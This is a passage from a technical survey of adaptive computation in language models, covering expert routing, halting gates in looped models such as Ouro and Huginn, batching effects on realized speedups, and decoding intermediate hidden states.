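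Systems such as LongCat-Flash control only the average number of active experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this still allows short bursts of heavy computation, and recommends adding limits at run time.

All these methods assume that a router can identify which tokens need more computation, but *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. The study used correct solutions to hard mathematics problems to test the last expert layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that uses a fixed number of experts per token. For each token, it compared the router's choice with 32 alternative sets of experts that needed the same computation. Nearly every set predicted the next token well on easy tokens, but on hard tokens, where the choice made a difference, the router's set rarely ranked near the top. A router that chooses experts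 poorly on hard tokens may also be poor at choosing how many to use.

### What a head does when it doesn't always run

Researchers often describe heads by their function, as Voita and colleagues did, and test the description by switching a head off and measuring what gets worse. This test is harder to interpret when the set of heads varies. If BudgetFormer runs three of eight heads and a researcher disables the top-ranked one before the selection, the fourth-ranked head takes its place, so the result measures the difference between the two heads. If the disabled head wasn't going to run on that input, nothing changes, although the head may be essential on other inputs. A researcher who claims that a head links verbs to their subjects therefore has to state on which inputs the head runs, how much weight it gets and, in a looped model, at which iteration.

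Functions can also move. As Voita and colleagues removed more heads, some that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too.

The problem exists to some extent even when every head runs. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heads that copy information from a long text. They hid a short passage in a long document and counted a head as retrieving at a step if its strongest attention fell on a token of that passage and the model then wrote the same token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of about 13 of the 1,024 heads retrieved at each step, but 238 did so at least once. The sets of heads retrieving at consecutive steps overlapped by only 28%, measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either set. Their overlap with a fixed list of the 20 best retrieval heads was 35%.

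Disabling the heads that were retrieving at each step hurt accuracy far more than disabling the same number from the fixed list. The comparison favours this result because Lin and colleagues picked those heads after seeing which ones had pointed to the token the model wrote. Still, a fixed list misses many of the heads that copy at a given step, so a system that used such a list to decide which heads to keep could switch off some that are needed for the task.

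An operator who records the router's choices can rule out the skipped heads as contributors to a layer's output. This isn't possible in an ordinary transformer, because every head adds something to every token.

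## Looped language models that choose their depth: Ouro

Huginn and Ouro, two looped language models released in 2025, can run a different number of iterations for each token. Both have billions of parameters, far more than the models researchers first used to test learned halting. Several papers in 2026 measured how much computation such models actually save.

### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) described Huginn in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. It has 3.5 billion parameters, with two layers before its repeated four-layer block and two after it. After each iteration, the system computes the KL divergence between the current next-token probabilities and those from the previous iteration, and stops when it falls below 0.0005. This rule needs no trained gate. Suppose that only two words are possible and the probability of the likelier one rises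 from 0.70 to 0.72. The divergence is 0.00097, so the loop continues. If the next iteration moves the probability to 0.73, the divergence is 0.00025 and the loop stops for that token. The rule detects only that the prediction has settled, so the loop can stop on a wrong prediction.

Zhu and colleagues introduced Ouro, a family of ByteDance models that repeat their whole stack of layers up to four times. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers. The larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, so it can execute up to 192 layers per token. Both were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Their halting gate produces stopping probabilities the same way PonderNet's does.

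Training had two stages. In the first, the gate and the model learned together from the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=1}^{4}p_t\,\mathcal{L}_t-\beta H(p)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of stopping after iteration $t$, $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the prediction loss at that iteration, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the four probabilities. Without the entropy term, the gate would put all its probability on the last iteration, which usually predicts best. The term rewards spreading the probability evenly, which amounts to a uniform prior.

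In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the model and trained only the gate, based on how much each further iteration lowered the loss. If a token's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6 at the second iteration and to 1.59 at the third, the gate learns to continue after the first iteration and stop after the second.

Ouro matched ordinary models with two to three times as many parameters on general, mathematical and coding tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to better use of knowledge, not to storing more of it. On MMLU, using the trained gate to decide when to stop gave the best accuracy at every average number of iterations. Stopping when the change in the hidden state fell below a threshold came within one or two points of it. Further training with reinforcement learning improved the models little. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the fast text-generation software used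 in such training, which assumes that every token takes the same path through the model.

Ouro's released code doesn't save any computation. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) points out that the code runs all four iterations for every token and uses the gate only to choose which iteration's hidden state to read. Ouro's average number of iterations is therefore the number a faster implementation might run.

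### Expected and realized iterations

The gate only produces probabilities, so the saving depends on the exit rule that decides when to stop. In the PonderNet example, the probabilities of stopping after one, two, three and four iterations were 0.2, 0.24, 0.336 and 0.224, which gives an expected 2.58 iterations. If an operator stops each token once the running total of these probabilities reaches 90%, this token runs all four iterations, because the total is only 0.776 after three. The same happens to any token with more than 10% of its probability on the last iteration, however low its expected number of iterations. An engineer who reported 2.58 iterations out of four would claim a saving of 35% when the server saves nothing on this token.

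In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained more than 100 models at Apple to find out how often this happens. The models had 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and those with gates ran at most eight iterations. The first group was trained much as in ACT, with the loss measured on a single prediction made from a mixture, the weighted average of a token's hidden states over all eight iterations.

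The gates trained this way predicted 3.6 to 3.8 iterations per token. Under the 90% rule, tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 iterations. The prior alone does not explain the gap, because a token whose probabilities exactly matched the prior would have stopped after six iterations.

An operator can lower the threshold to run fewer iterations, but quality then gets much worse. Wu and colleagues measured quality in bits per byte, the prediction loss for each byte of text. Lower is better, and their smallest and largest models differed by 0.24. With a 50% threshold, the model with 370 million parameters ran three iterations on average, and its loss rose from 1.081 to 1.276. A looped model of the same size without a gate, trained with randomly varying numbers of iterations, had a loss of 1.108 when every token ran three. At every size, the gated model had a higher loss than the ungated one once it saved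 more than about one iteration. PonderNet's random draw runs the expected number of iterations on average, but it raised these models' loss by about 0.2 bits per byte.

### What the training loss leaves out

The mixture loss doesn't train the model to predict well from one iteration alone, and a model that exits early can use only the iterations it has run so far. Even without early stopping, the loss rose from 1.081 to 1.256 when Wu and colleagues ran all eight iterations of the 370-million-parameter model and made the prediction from the last hidden state instead of the average.

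PonderNet's own loss, which scores every iteration, removed this penalty but did not make tokens stop early. The gate's probabilities weight the losses, so an iteration with a low probability gets little training and predicts badly, and training then lowers its probability further. In the 140-million-parameter model, the expected number of iterations rose from 3.0 to about 5.5 during training, well above the prior's average of 3.1. At 370 million parameters, tokens still ran more than six iterations under a rule that stopped them once their cumulative stopping probability reached 5%.

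A prior with ten times the weight broke the cycle. When Wu and colleagues forced every token in the smallest model to stop after one iteration, the loss was 1.711 with the weak prior and 1.317 with the strong one. The strong prior did not produce this improvement in models trained on the mixture, so the method needs both changes. Raising the weight tenfold again made the gate give nearly every token the same depth, so the prior can also be too strong.

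After both changes, the gate of the 370-million-parameter model predicted an average of 4.1 iterations per token, but tokens ran for 2.8. The actual number is now below the expected one because of the low threshold, which stops a token once its cumulative stopping probability reaches 30%. In the four-iteration example, this rule stops the token after two iterations, although the expected number is 2.58.

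### Batched iterations

When a server generates several texts together, each step runs until the token that needs the most iterations is done. The server's compute therefore depends on this maximum, called the batched iterations. When the repaired 370-million-parameter model generated 32 texts together, its tokens needed 2.8 iterations on average, but each step ran 4.4 on average.

| Model | Exit threshold | Most iterations allowed | Expected | Realized | Batched, 32 texts |
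|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 million parameters, mixture loss | 90% | 8 | 3.74 | 7.76 | 8.0 (calculated) |
| 1.3 billion parameters, mixture loss | 90% | 8 | 3.61 | 7.61 | not measured |
| 370 million parameters, every iteration scored, strong prior | 30% | 8 | 4.07 | 2.83 | 4.40 |
| 770 million parameters, every iteration scored, strong prior | 30% | 8 | 4.00 | 2.75 | 4.37 |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | 50% | 4 | 3.41 | 3.55 | 3.96 |

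Wu and colleagues timed the repaired 370-million-parameter model on an Nvidia H200 chip. With one text, it generated tokens 2.08 times as fast as with all eight iterations, close to the 2.17 times it would have reached with a fixed depth equal to its average. With 32 texts, the speedup was 1.62 instead of a possible 2.25. The speedup was only 1.18 for reading a single prompt of 2,048 tokens, because a server processes all the tokens of a prompt together and one of them nearly always uses many iterations.

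The gate's advantage in quality shrank in the same way. The gated model's loss was 0.022 lower than that of the ungated model at 2.8 iterations. Against the ungated model at 4.4 iterations, the number the batch has to run, the difference was 0.001, and at 770 million parameters it was 0.003.

Even the larger figure overstates the gate's benefit, because the ungated model had rarely trained at three iterations or fewer. When Wu and colleagues retrained the smallest ungated model with shallower depths, the gate's lead at about three iterations fell from 0.021 to 0.006. A model trained to run exactly three iterations did as well as a gated one that averaged about three, but it can't switch to another depth afterwards without doing worse. The smallest such model's loss rose from 1.224 at three iterations to 1.343 at eight, while a gated model works at any depth.

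Generating one text at a time avoids the wait but leaves gaps in the stored keys and values. If later tokens can't attend to a stopped token at deeper iterations, the 370-million-parameter model does worse than the ungated one by 0.035. If the system reuses the keys and values from the iteration where the token stopped, as Huginn does, the model still does better than the ungated one by 0.020. Copied keys and values ruined CALM's output, probably because they came from a different layer, whereas in a looped model they come from the same layer. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why reuse works. The reused keys and values differ by 13% to 26% from those the model would have computed for the stopped token.

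### How much a gate could gain

Wu and colleagues also propose a test to run before training a gate, which is to measure how much more iterations would improve the predictions. A gate can't gain more than this over a fixed depth, because stopping some tokens early should not predict better than running them all to the end. In their 370-million-parameter model, going from three iterations to eight lowered the loss by only 0.020. After adding a small allowance for how they had trained the ungated model, they estimated that a gate could gain at most about 0.03 for single texts and 0.01 for batches of 32.

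Ouro has far more to gain from choosing its depth. The 2.6-billion-parameter model's loss is 2.49 after one iteration, 1.76 after two, 1.33 after three and 1.25 after four. With the gate's threshold at 5%, tokens took 2.44 iterations on average and had a loss of 1.271, while a fixed depth of 2.44 would give about 1.571. The gate clearly helps a single text. But with 32 tokens processed together, the batch took 3.61 iterations, and a fixed depth of 3.61 comes within 0.012 of the gate's loss. With 2,048 tokens, the fixed depth did better.

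At the 50% threshold in the table, which preserves Ouro's full quality, tokens skip about 11% of the iterations and a batch of 32 skips 1%.

### Gates and simple confidence rules

Popescu and colleagues asked whether a looped model needs a trained gate. They trained small models on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, computed modulo 23. The models had a block of four layers that could run up to six times. Some had a gate trained with the weighted loss above. Others had no gate and weighted the losses the same way for every input, with 0.3 for the first iteration, 0.21 for the second, and so on, and the remaining 0.168 for the last. After training, the gateless models stopped looping when the gap between the two highest scores exceeded a threshold.

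With this rule, the gateless models needed an average of 1.38 iterations to reach 95% accuracy and 1.55 to reach 99%. Models with a linear gate trained under the same prior needed 2.80 iterations for 95% and never reached 98%.

To test whether the gate caused the problem, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. On the models trained without a gate, the new gates stopped tokens early with almost no loss of accuracy. On the models trained with a gate, a new gate did no better than the old one. So training with a gate had damaged the hidden states, and no exit rule could repair them afterwards. This agrees with the feedback that Wu and colleagues found. A strong prior works partly because it pushes the gate's weights towards fixed weights.

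The results were closer on the released Ouro models, used without retraining. Popescu and colleagues compared the gate with the best simple rule on six multiple-choice tests at each of the two model sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, used fewer iterations in seven, and did both in three. The accuracy differences were mostly below one point and came from single runs. No single rule was best in every comparison, so an operator would still need separate data to choose one for each task.

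The rule for choosing a stopping threshold can change which method saves more computation. Pagadala compared Ouro 1.4B's gate with a small classifier that predicts whether the current answer will stay the same through the remaining iterations. For each method, Pagadala used separate data to choose the threshold that saved the most computation while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy, then tested both methods on 8,517 unseen questions, with one stopping decision per question. The gate saved more than the classifier, by 2.2% of the four-iteration budget. When a statistical upper bound on the accuracy loss also had to stay below one point, the classifier saved 5.3% more than the gate.

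Most thresholds chosen by the looser rule lost more than one point on the unseen questions. The classifier showed no clear advantage over an untrained rule that, like Huginn's, stops when the predictions settle. On Social IQa, a test of social reasoning that Pagadala had not used to choose thresholds, the classifier lost 3.26 points, while Ouro's gate stayed within its limit. The savings are estimates because Pagadala computed them from stored results of full-depth runs.

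### Measured time and batch size

Popescu and colleagues also reported time savings on an Nvidia RTX 5070 Ti. In the arithmetic models, a confidence rule cut the average number of iterations from 6 to 1.26 at 100% accuracy, and the time per example from 0.066 to 0.049 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.36 times. For Ouro 1.4B with the trained gate, the speedups were 1.24 to 1.58 times. This appears to contradict Wu and colleagues, whose batches gained almost nothing from Ouro's gate at full quality.

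Batch size could explain the difference, but we can't tell from these timings. Popescu and colleagues don't give a batch size. Every Ouro speedup they report equals four divided by the average number of iterations (4 / 2.53 = 1.58, for example), and they call these figures estimates. They therefore seem to assume that each skipped iteration saves its full share of the time, which may not hold when inputs are batched.

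The timings of the arithmetic models look like real measurements. At 0.066 milliseconds per example, the chip was almost certainly processing many examples at once. Iterations fell by 79% but time fell by only 26%. Either the wait for the slowest example or the fixed time spent outside the loop could explain the smaller drop in time.

Wu and colleagues' timings give better evidence on batch size. With the same model and threshold, the speedup was 2.08 for a single text and 1.62 for a batch of 32. Batch size matters, but the two teams also differ in what they count as preserved quality. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Popescu and colleagues accept a fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 82.4% for the speedup of 1.58. Wu and colleagues set Ouro's threshold so that its loss hardly changed, which leaves few iterations to skip. A model can still choose the right multiple-choice answer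 after fewer iterations, even if stopping early measurably worsens the probabilities it assigns to ordinary text.

It also matters whether a model chooses its depth for each input or for each token. Popescu and colleagues define one exit depth for each input, so the tokens of a question never wait for one another. Wu and colleagues let each token stop separately. Batch size does not explain why the mixture-trained gates failed, because their tokens ran nearly all eight iterations even when the batch held only one input.

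### Refilling the batch between iterations

A server can avoid the wait by forming a new batch after every iteration and replacing stopped tokens with tokens from other texts. Bae and colleagues measured this idea for Mixture-of-Recursions but didn't count the time spent reading prompts, scheduling, and updating the stored keys and values. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) built a complete server in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* and included all three in their measurements.

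Their scheduler keeps separate queues for new prompts, tokens about to enter the loop, tokens inside it, and tokens that have left it and need the final output step. It can run these stages in any order. If the gate's decision arrived only when an iteration ended, the chip would sit idle while the scheduler assembled the next batch. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore have the gate decide one iteration ahead, which leaves time to prepare the batch but forces every token to run at least two iterations. They report no loss of accuracy from this.

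The largest possible speedup follows from the operation counts. If the layers and steps outside the loop take $F_0$ operations, one iteration takes $F_r$, the limit is $r_{\max}$ iterations and the average token runs $\bar d$, then

$$S=\frac{F_0+r_{\max}F_r}{F_0+\bar d\,F_r}$$

For Ouro, $F_0$ is tiny, so an average of 2.5 iterations out of four allows a speedup of about 1.6. Reading the prompt still takes as long as before. If it takes 20% of the total time, the overall speedup falls to 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/1.6) = 1.43. In the experiments, reading the prompt took between 3.7% and 36% of the total time, and the share was largest for long scientific articles.

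On an Nvidia H100 chip, Ouro 1.4B with early stopping generated 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as it did when the server ran all four iterations for every token. This was 96% to 99% of the estimated maximum. Huginn's speedup was 1.30 to 1.37 times, or 83% to 96% of the maximum. Huginn did best when the server let the batch shrink as tokens stopped instead of refilling it, because a new token can enter Huginn's loop only after the layers outside it have run, and running them for a few tokens at a time is slow. Early stopping also lets the server handle more requests per second before queues build up, but this advantage disappears at thresholds where few tokens stop early.

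Continuous depth batching therefore removes most of the gap between realized and batched iterations. As Wu and colleagues point out, it does not change the realized number, so a gate that lets tokens run nearly to the limit still saves almost nothing. Full depth is also a weak baseline, because running every Ouro token for exactly three iterations would speed up generation by about 1.33 times with ordinary software, which matches the low end of the measured range. The gate is worth using only if it gives better answers than a fixed depth with the same amount of computation.

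### Reusing keys and values in Ouro

Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) provide that comparison in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*. Like Wu and colleagues, they let later tokens read a stopped token's last keys and values in place of the missing ones. The server stores each entry once and points the deeper iterations to it, so memory falls along with computation. This worked with Ouro's released models without retraining. The table gives the average share of first attempts that were correct, across four tests of written answers for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and six for a 2.6-billion-parameter version tuned for long reasoning. In the gated rows, the prompt ran at full depth and the averages cover only the generated tokens.

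| When tokens stop | Ouro 1.4B: average iterations | Ouro 1.4B: correct | Ouro 2.6B Thinking: average iterations | Ouro 2.6B Thinking: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always after 2 | 2.00 | 35.8% | 2.00 | 48.9% |
| Gate, 30% threshold | 2.39 | 59.5% | 2.24 | 58.4% |
| Always after 3 | 3.00 | 60.5% | 3.00 | 61.8% |
| Gate, 50% threshold | 3.05 | 62.9% | 2.83 | 62.3% |
| Always after 4 | 4.00 | 64.2% | 4.00 | 62.1% |

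The larger model matched its full-depth score with 29% fewer iterations, which supports Mishra and colleagues' claim of savings of up to 30%. But a fixed depth of three iterations saved 25% and scored only half a point less, a difference too small to be meaningful on tests of this size. The gate helped more clearly in the smaller model, where it scored 2.4 points higher than three fixed iterations with almost the same compute. It also helped more clearly at lower depths, where letting a minority of tokens go beyond two iterations raised the scores by 24 points in one model and 10 in the other.

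The gate varied the depth less than its design suggests. Almost no tokens stopped after one iteration, most stopped after two or three, depending on the threshold, and neighbouring tokens usually stopped at the same depth. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the first training stage, which applies the regularization to each token separately. If there are two possible depths and the prior gives each half the probability, the loss pushes every token towards an even split, whether the token is a comma or the answer to a sum.

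Their remedy is to compare the prior with the average over all the tokens in a training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\pi_i(d)\,\ell_{i,d}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi^p)$$

Here $\pi_i(d)$ is token $i$'s probability of stopping at depth $d$, $\ell_{i,d}$ is its loss there, $\bar\pi$ is the average of the tokens' distributions and $\pi^p$ is the prior. One token can now put all its probability on the first depth and another on the second, because their average can still match the prior. In models of 160 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, this produced confident gates and a spread of depths that hardly changed with the threshold. When a gate puts nearly all of a token's probability on one iteration, the mean and the 90% point coincide, which also closes the gap between expected and realized iterations.

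The wider spread made the reused keys and values a poorer substitute, and predictions got worse. Mishra and colleagues corrected this by alternating ordinary training steps with steps in which tokens stopped early and later tokens read the reused keys and values. After this training, stopping early gave better predictions than running all four iterations. They have not tried the method on a model of Ouro's size.

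Their system does fewer operations but is not yet faster on a busy machine. Wu and colleagues report that, with 32 texts in a batch, it ran more slowly than using four fixed iterations for every token. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their serving software is not optimal.

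## Does depth follow difficulty, and can the choice be inspected?

Adaptive depth makes sense only if some tokens need more computation than others and the model can identify them. If a model predicts better with a gate than at a fixed depth with the same average, as Ouro does on single texts, the gate must be choosing tokens better than chance. But this doesn't show what the gate responds to, or whether the tokens that get more iterations are the hard ones.

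Researchers can't use ordinary text to test whether depth follows difficulty, because nobody knows how much computation each token needs. There is no correct number of iterations to compare with the model's choice. In "17 × 24 = 408", the digits of the answer look hard, but a model may have memorized the product. Prediction loss doesn't measure difficulty, because it is also high on random strings, where more computation doesn't help. Researchers could record the iteration at which a prediction stops changing, but that number depends on the model as well as the token, since a larger block does more in each pass.

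### ANIRA: tasks with known difficulty

Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* by training small looped models on artificial tasks whose difficulty they control. In one task, the model evaluates an arithmetic expression with 3 to 16 operations, modulo 23. In another, it reads a list of dependencies among 3 to 30 items and names everything that one item depends on. A third set of tasks covers 23 standard algorithmic problems, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, at many input sizes. The models answer without writing out any steps, so the extra work for a harder case has to happen inside the network.

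ANIRA has one layer before the loop, a one-layer block that runs up to 6 times (14 for arithmetic), and one layer after it. ANIRA-E, the early variant, fixes each token's depth before the loop starts. A small network reads the hidden state after the first layer and assigns a probability to each possible depth, and the token runs for the most probable depth. ANIRA-O, the online variant, has a halting gate like PonderNet's that gives a stopping probability after every iteration, and the token stops when the cumulative stopping probability reaches 50%.

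Both variants train on the same loss, which contains no information about difficulty:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\gamma\,\big(\log b\;\mathbb{E}[d]-H(q)\big)+\text{constant}$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the prediction loss on the answer, $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is the expected depth and $H(q)$ is the entropy of the probabilities over depths, with the last two averaged over all tokens. The arithmetic models use $\gamma=0.1$ and $b=1.25$, so each additional expected iteration per token adds about 0.02 to the loss. Training therefore favors an extra iteration only if it lowers $L_{\text{CE}}$ by more than that.

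Both variants learned to run more iterations on longer expressions and larger dependency lists. The online variant usually reached the same accuracy with fewer iterations, presumably because it can check the intermediate result before continuing, while the early variant must allow for the worst case.

These tasks set the difficulty of a whole problem. To test individual tokens, Moosa and colleagues used an artificial language with its own grammar. Some sentence beginnings allow many structures and others allow few, so the difficulty changes from token to token. They ran a standard parsing program over the same text and counted how much work it did at each token. The table shows rank correlations between these counts and the models' expected depth. A value of +1 means that both put the tokens in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are reversed.

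| Measure from the parser | Early variant | Online variant |
|---|---|---|
| Possible structures that a token opens up | +0.67 | +0.46 |
| Phrases that a token completes | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Additions performed by the parser | +0.62 | +0.46 |
| Multiplications performed by the parser | +0.65 | +0.49 |

The correlations all have the expected signs, but they are moderate, and they compare the model with a single parser, which may not work the way the model does. The early variant's higher values therefore don't show that it allocates computation better.

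Early in training, both variants quickly raised their depth, often close to the maximum. They learned easy cases before hard ones. Later, they cut the number of iterations without losing accuracy. Stopping training before those cuts would give an accurate model that saved little computation.

The models could use more computation on larger problems without having learned a general method. On the algorithmic problems, depth kept following input size, but accuracy dropped sharply at sizes missing from the training data, even sizes between two that the models had trained on. In arithmetic, all the models, including a looped model with a fixed depth and an ordinary transformer, were nearly perfect up to 16 operations and failed on longer expressions. The online variant's accuracy fell more slowly but was still low. PonderNet did generalize to larger problems on the parity task, where the same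 operation works at every size. A high iteration count can therefore reflect the size of a problem, but it is not evidence that the answer is right.

Moosa and colleagues also tested the gates on ordinary language. They added both kinds to a looped version of Llama that runs eight iterations, trained it on 5 billion tokens of mathematical text, and tested it on school word problems from GSM-Symbolic. This test has a main version and two harder ones that add one or two clauses to each question.

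| Version of the test | Fixed depth of 8: accuracy | Early variant: accuracy | Early variant: average depth | Online variant: accuracy | Online variant: average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 46.3% | 45.7% | 6.06 | 43.7% | 4.11 |
| One clause added | 23.5% | 24.1% | 6.00 | 23.0% | 4.11 |
| Two clauses added | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.98 | 5.1% | 4.00 |

The depth did not rise even though the questions became much harder. The gates still saved computation, since the online variant halved the number of iterations and lost at most 2.6 points.

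### Eight looped models on ordinary questions

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examines eight released models with 1.3 to 3.5 billion parameters. Four are versions of Ouro, two of them tuned to write long reasoning. LoopUS is an ordinary model converted into a loop, with its own halting gate. The other three, Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, start the loop from random numbers, receive the prompt again at every iteration and have no trained gate.

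Olszowiec and colleagues let each model write an answer at full depth. They then ran the finished text through the model again and recorded the most probable next token after every iteration. A token counts as fixed from the first iteration after which its top choice never changes. These are the results on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Iterations run | Answer tokens fixed at iteration 1 | 90% of answer tokens fixed by iteration |
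|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 6 | 82% | 3 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 6 | 83% | 2 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 6 | 89% | 2 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 6 | 90% | 2 |
| Parcae 1.3B | 8 | 90% | 2 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | 2 |
| LoopUS 1.7B | 20 | 34% | 2 |
| Huginn 3.5B | 16 | 42% | 8 |

On average across this and three other sets of prompts, the first six models settled 76% to 89% of their answer tokens at the first iteration. LoopUS settled nearly all of its tokens at the second, and only Huginn settled them gradually.

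This doesn't mean that one iteration is enough. If 82% of tokens are fixed at the first iteration, 18 tokens in a 100-token answer still change, and any of them can make a calculation wrong. In the fixed-depth tests described earlier, Ouro 1.4B gave far more correct answers with four iterations than with two. Measuring on finished text also misses some of the damage, because every position reads earlier tokens that the model chose at full depth. In the same six models, 73% to 88% of the total change in the probabilities came after the top choice was fixed. These later changes matter more when a system samples from the probabilities than when it always picks the most probable token, where they matter little.

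More iterations can also make predictions worse. The two base Ouro models, which were trained with four iterations, predicted best at iteration 3 or 4 on the tokens of the prompt, where the correct next token is known. In the smaller reasoning-tuned version, the later iterations corrected 7.0% of the predictions and spoiled 9.1%. This test measures how well a model predicts text that it is reading, so it is weak evidence of how well the model solves problems.

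By Olszowiec and colleagues' measure, Ouro's gate fired late, 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the token was fixed. That figure doesn't apply to normal use, because they ran Ouro for six iterations, two more than in training. With the usual four, a token fixed at the first iteration can run for at most three more. They also counted the gate as firing only once its output stayed above 0.5, while the usual rule stops when the cumulative probability of stopping reaches a threshold. If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45, no single output reaches 0.5, but the cumulative probability after three iterations is 0.69, so a 50% threshold stops there. The gate is still cautious under the usual rule, with most tokens running two or three iterations.

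These measures barely changed with problem difficulty. Between level 1, the easiest in MATH, and level 5, the hardest, the number of changes in a token's top choice differed by less than 0.08 in every model, and the share of tokens whose hidden state settled differed by less than three percentage points. In Ouro 1.4B, the gate's output peaked only 0.08 iterations later on the hardest problems. Each level had only 43 to 59 problems, but a strong effect would still have shown up.

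### Why the two studies disagree

In the ANIRA tasks, a harder problem requires more computation for the same few answer tokens. A language model can instead spread the computation over a longer answer. A level 5 problem may take 400 tokens and a level 1 problem 80, but most tokens in both finish a word, copy a number or continue a familiar phrase. The average depth per token could then stay the same while the total computation grows fivefold. This would also explain the flat depths on GSM-Symbolic if the model writes out its steps, because an extra clause adds a step without making the other steps harder.

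One exception in the study of eight models fits this explanation. When Olszowiec and colleagues asked Huginn for a single sum or product, its top prediction changed 1.3 times per token for one-digit numbers and 1.7 times for three-digit numbers. Popescu and colleagues likewise found that, on the modular arithmetic task, intermediate states followed the number of operations even without a gate. This is one reason simple confidence rules could compete with trained gates on that task.

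ANIRA and Ouro are also trained differently. ANIRA's loss penalizes every iteration, and the artificial tasks give the model nothing else to learn. Ouro's first training stage discourages large differences in depth between tokens, as Mishra and colleagues argued, and three of the eight models never learned to stop. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in many looped models each layer of the block converges to its own fixed state. Further iterations then repeat the same cycle and can't help on a hard problem.

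The GSM-Symbolic experiment suggests that the task matters more than the gate, since the gates that followed difficulty on artificial problems did not do so on word problems. But the model also changed, from a small one trained from scratch to a pretrained Llama, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model. Separating them would require training a language model with ANIRA's loss from the start and testing it on questions that it must answer in one token.

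### Decoding the state between iterations

The number of iterations a model uses doesn't show what it did in them. The most common way to find out is the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate hidden state and lists the highest-scoring tokens. If the top token for a sum is "17" after iteration 2 and "34" after iteration 5, the model may have computed 17 first and then doubled it.

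The output step of an ordinary transformer is trained only on the last layer's hidden states, so applying it to layer 10 may give meaningless results. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that a looped model avoids this problem because every iteration ends at the same point in the network as the final one. This argument is strongest for Ouro, which was trained on its predictions after every iteration.

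*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measured the effect of this training. At the ends of Ouro's first three iterations, the decoded top token matched the model's final choice up to 92% of the time. When only one layer of the last iteration remained, the match rate was 71%. Ouro 2.6B runs 192 layers for each token, and the output step was trained to read the state after only four of them.

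Looping helps inspection in two other ways. Olszowiec and colleagues measured where the attention heads in the last layer of the repeated block attend, and found that heads largely keep their roles from one iteration to the next. A description of such a head at one iteration is therefore a reasonable guide to what it does at the others. Wang and Reid found that a decoding tool fitted to one iteration of Huginn also works on the rest.

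But Huginn is harder to interpret than Ouro. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn by giving it questions such as (9 + 8) × 2 and telling it to reply with only the answer. They read the hidden states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes the state through the two layers that normally follow Huginn's loop. The two lenses often gave different results for the same state. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer".

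For the main test, Lu and colleagues took 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were single digits. If the model worked in steps, the intermediate result should rise in the ranking before the final result. Instead, both rose together in the first few iterations, with the final result ahead. Lu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning, but they don't rule it out. Huginn answered only 19% of questions of this type correctly, so there may not have been much reasoning to find. On school word problems without written steps, its accuracy was 3.1% at 4 iterations and 4.9% at 32. With written steps, it was at least 24.9%.

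Failing to decode something is also only weak evidence that it's absent. Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from many texts how a change in one hidden state affects a later one, then translates the earlier state using that estimate. When they translated Ouro's states all the way to the final output, the first three iterations seemed to contain only punctuation. When they translated each state only to the end of its own iteration, meaningful content appeared from the second iteration on. In a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, they decoded "Italy", a word that isn't in the prompt, inside an iteration. The translation lost the word at the boundary between two iterations, because Ouro converts its result into a form close to output tokens and then encodes it again. In Huginn, the method worked across about two iterations.

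### Steps recovered from hidden reasoning

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) recovered more from a different kind of model. They examined Coconut and CODI, two methods that replace written reasoning with hidden vectors. The model feeds each vector back to itself as though it were the next token, so extra computation adds positions to the sequence instead of iterations of a loop. The models they studied, based on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, used six such vectors.

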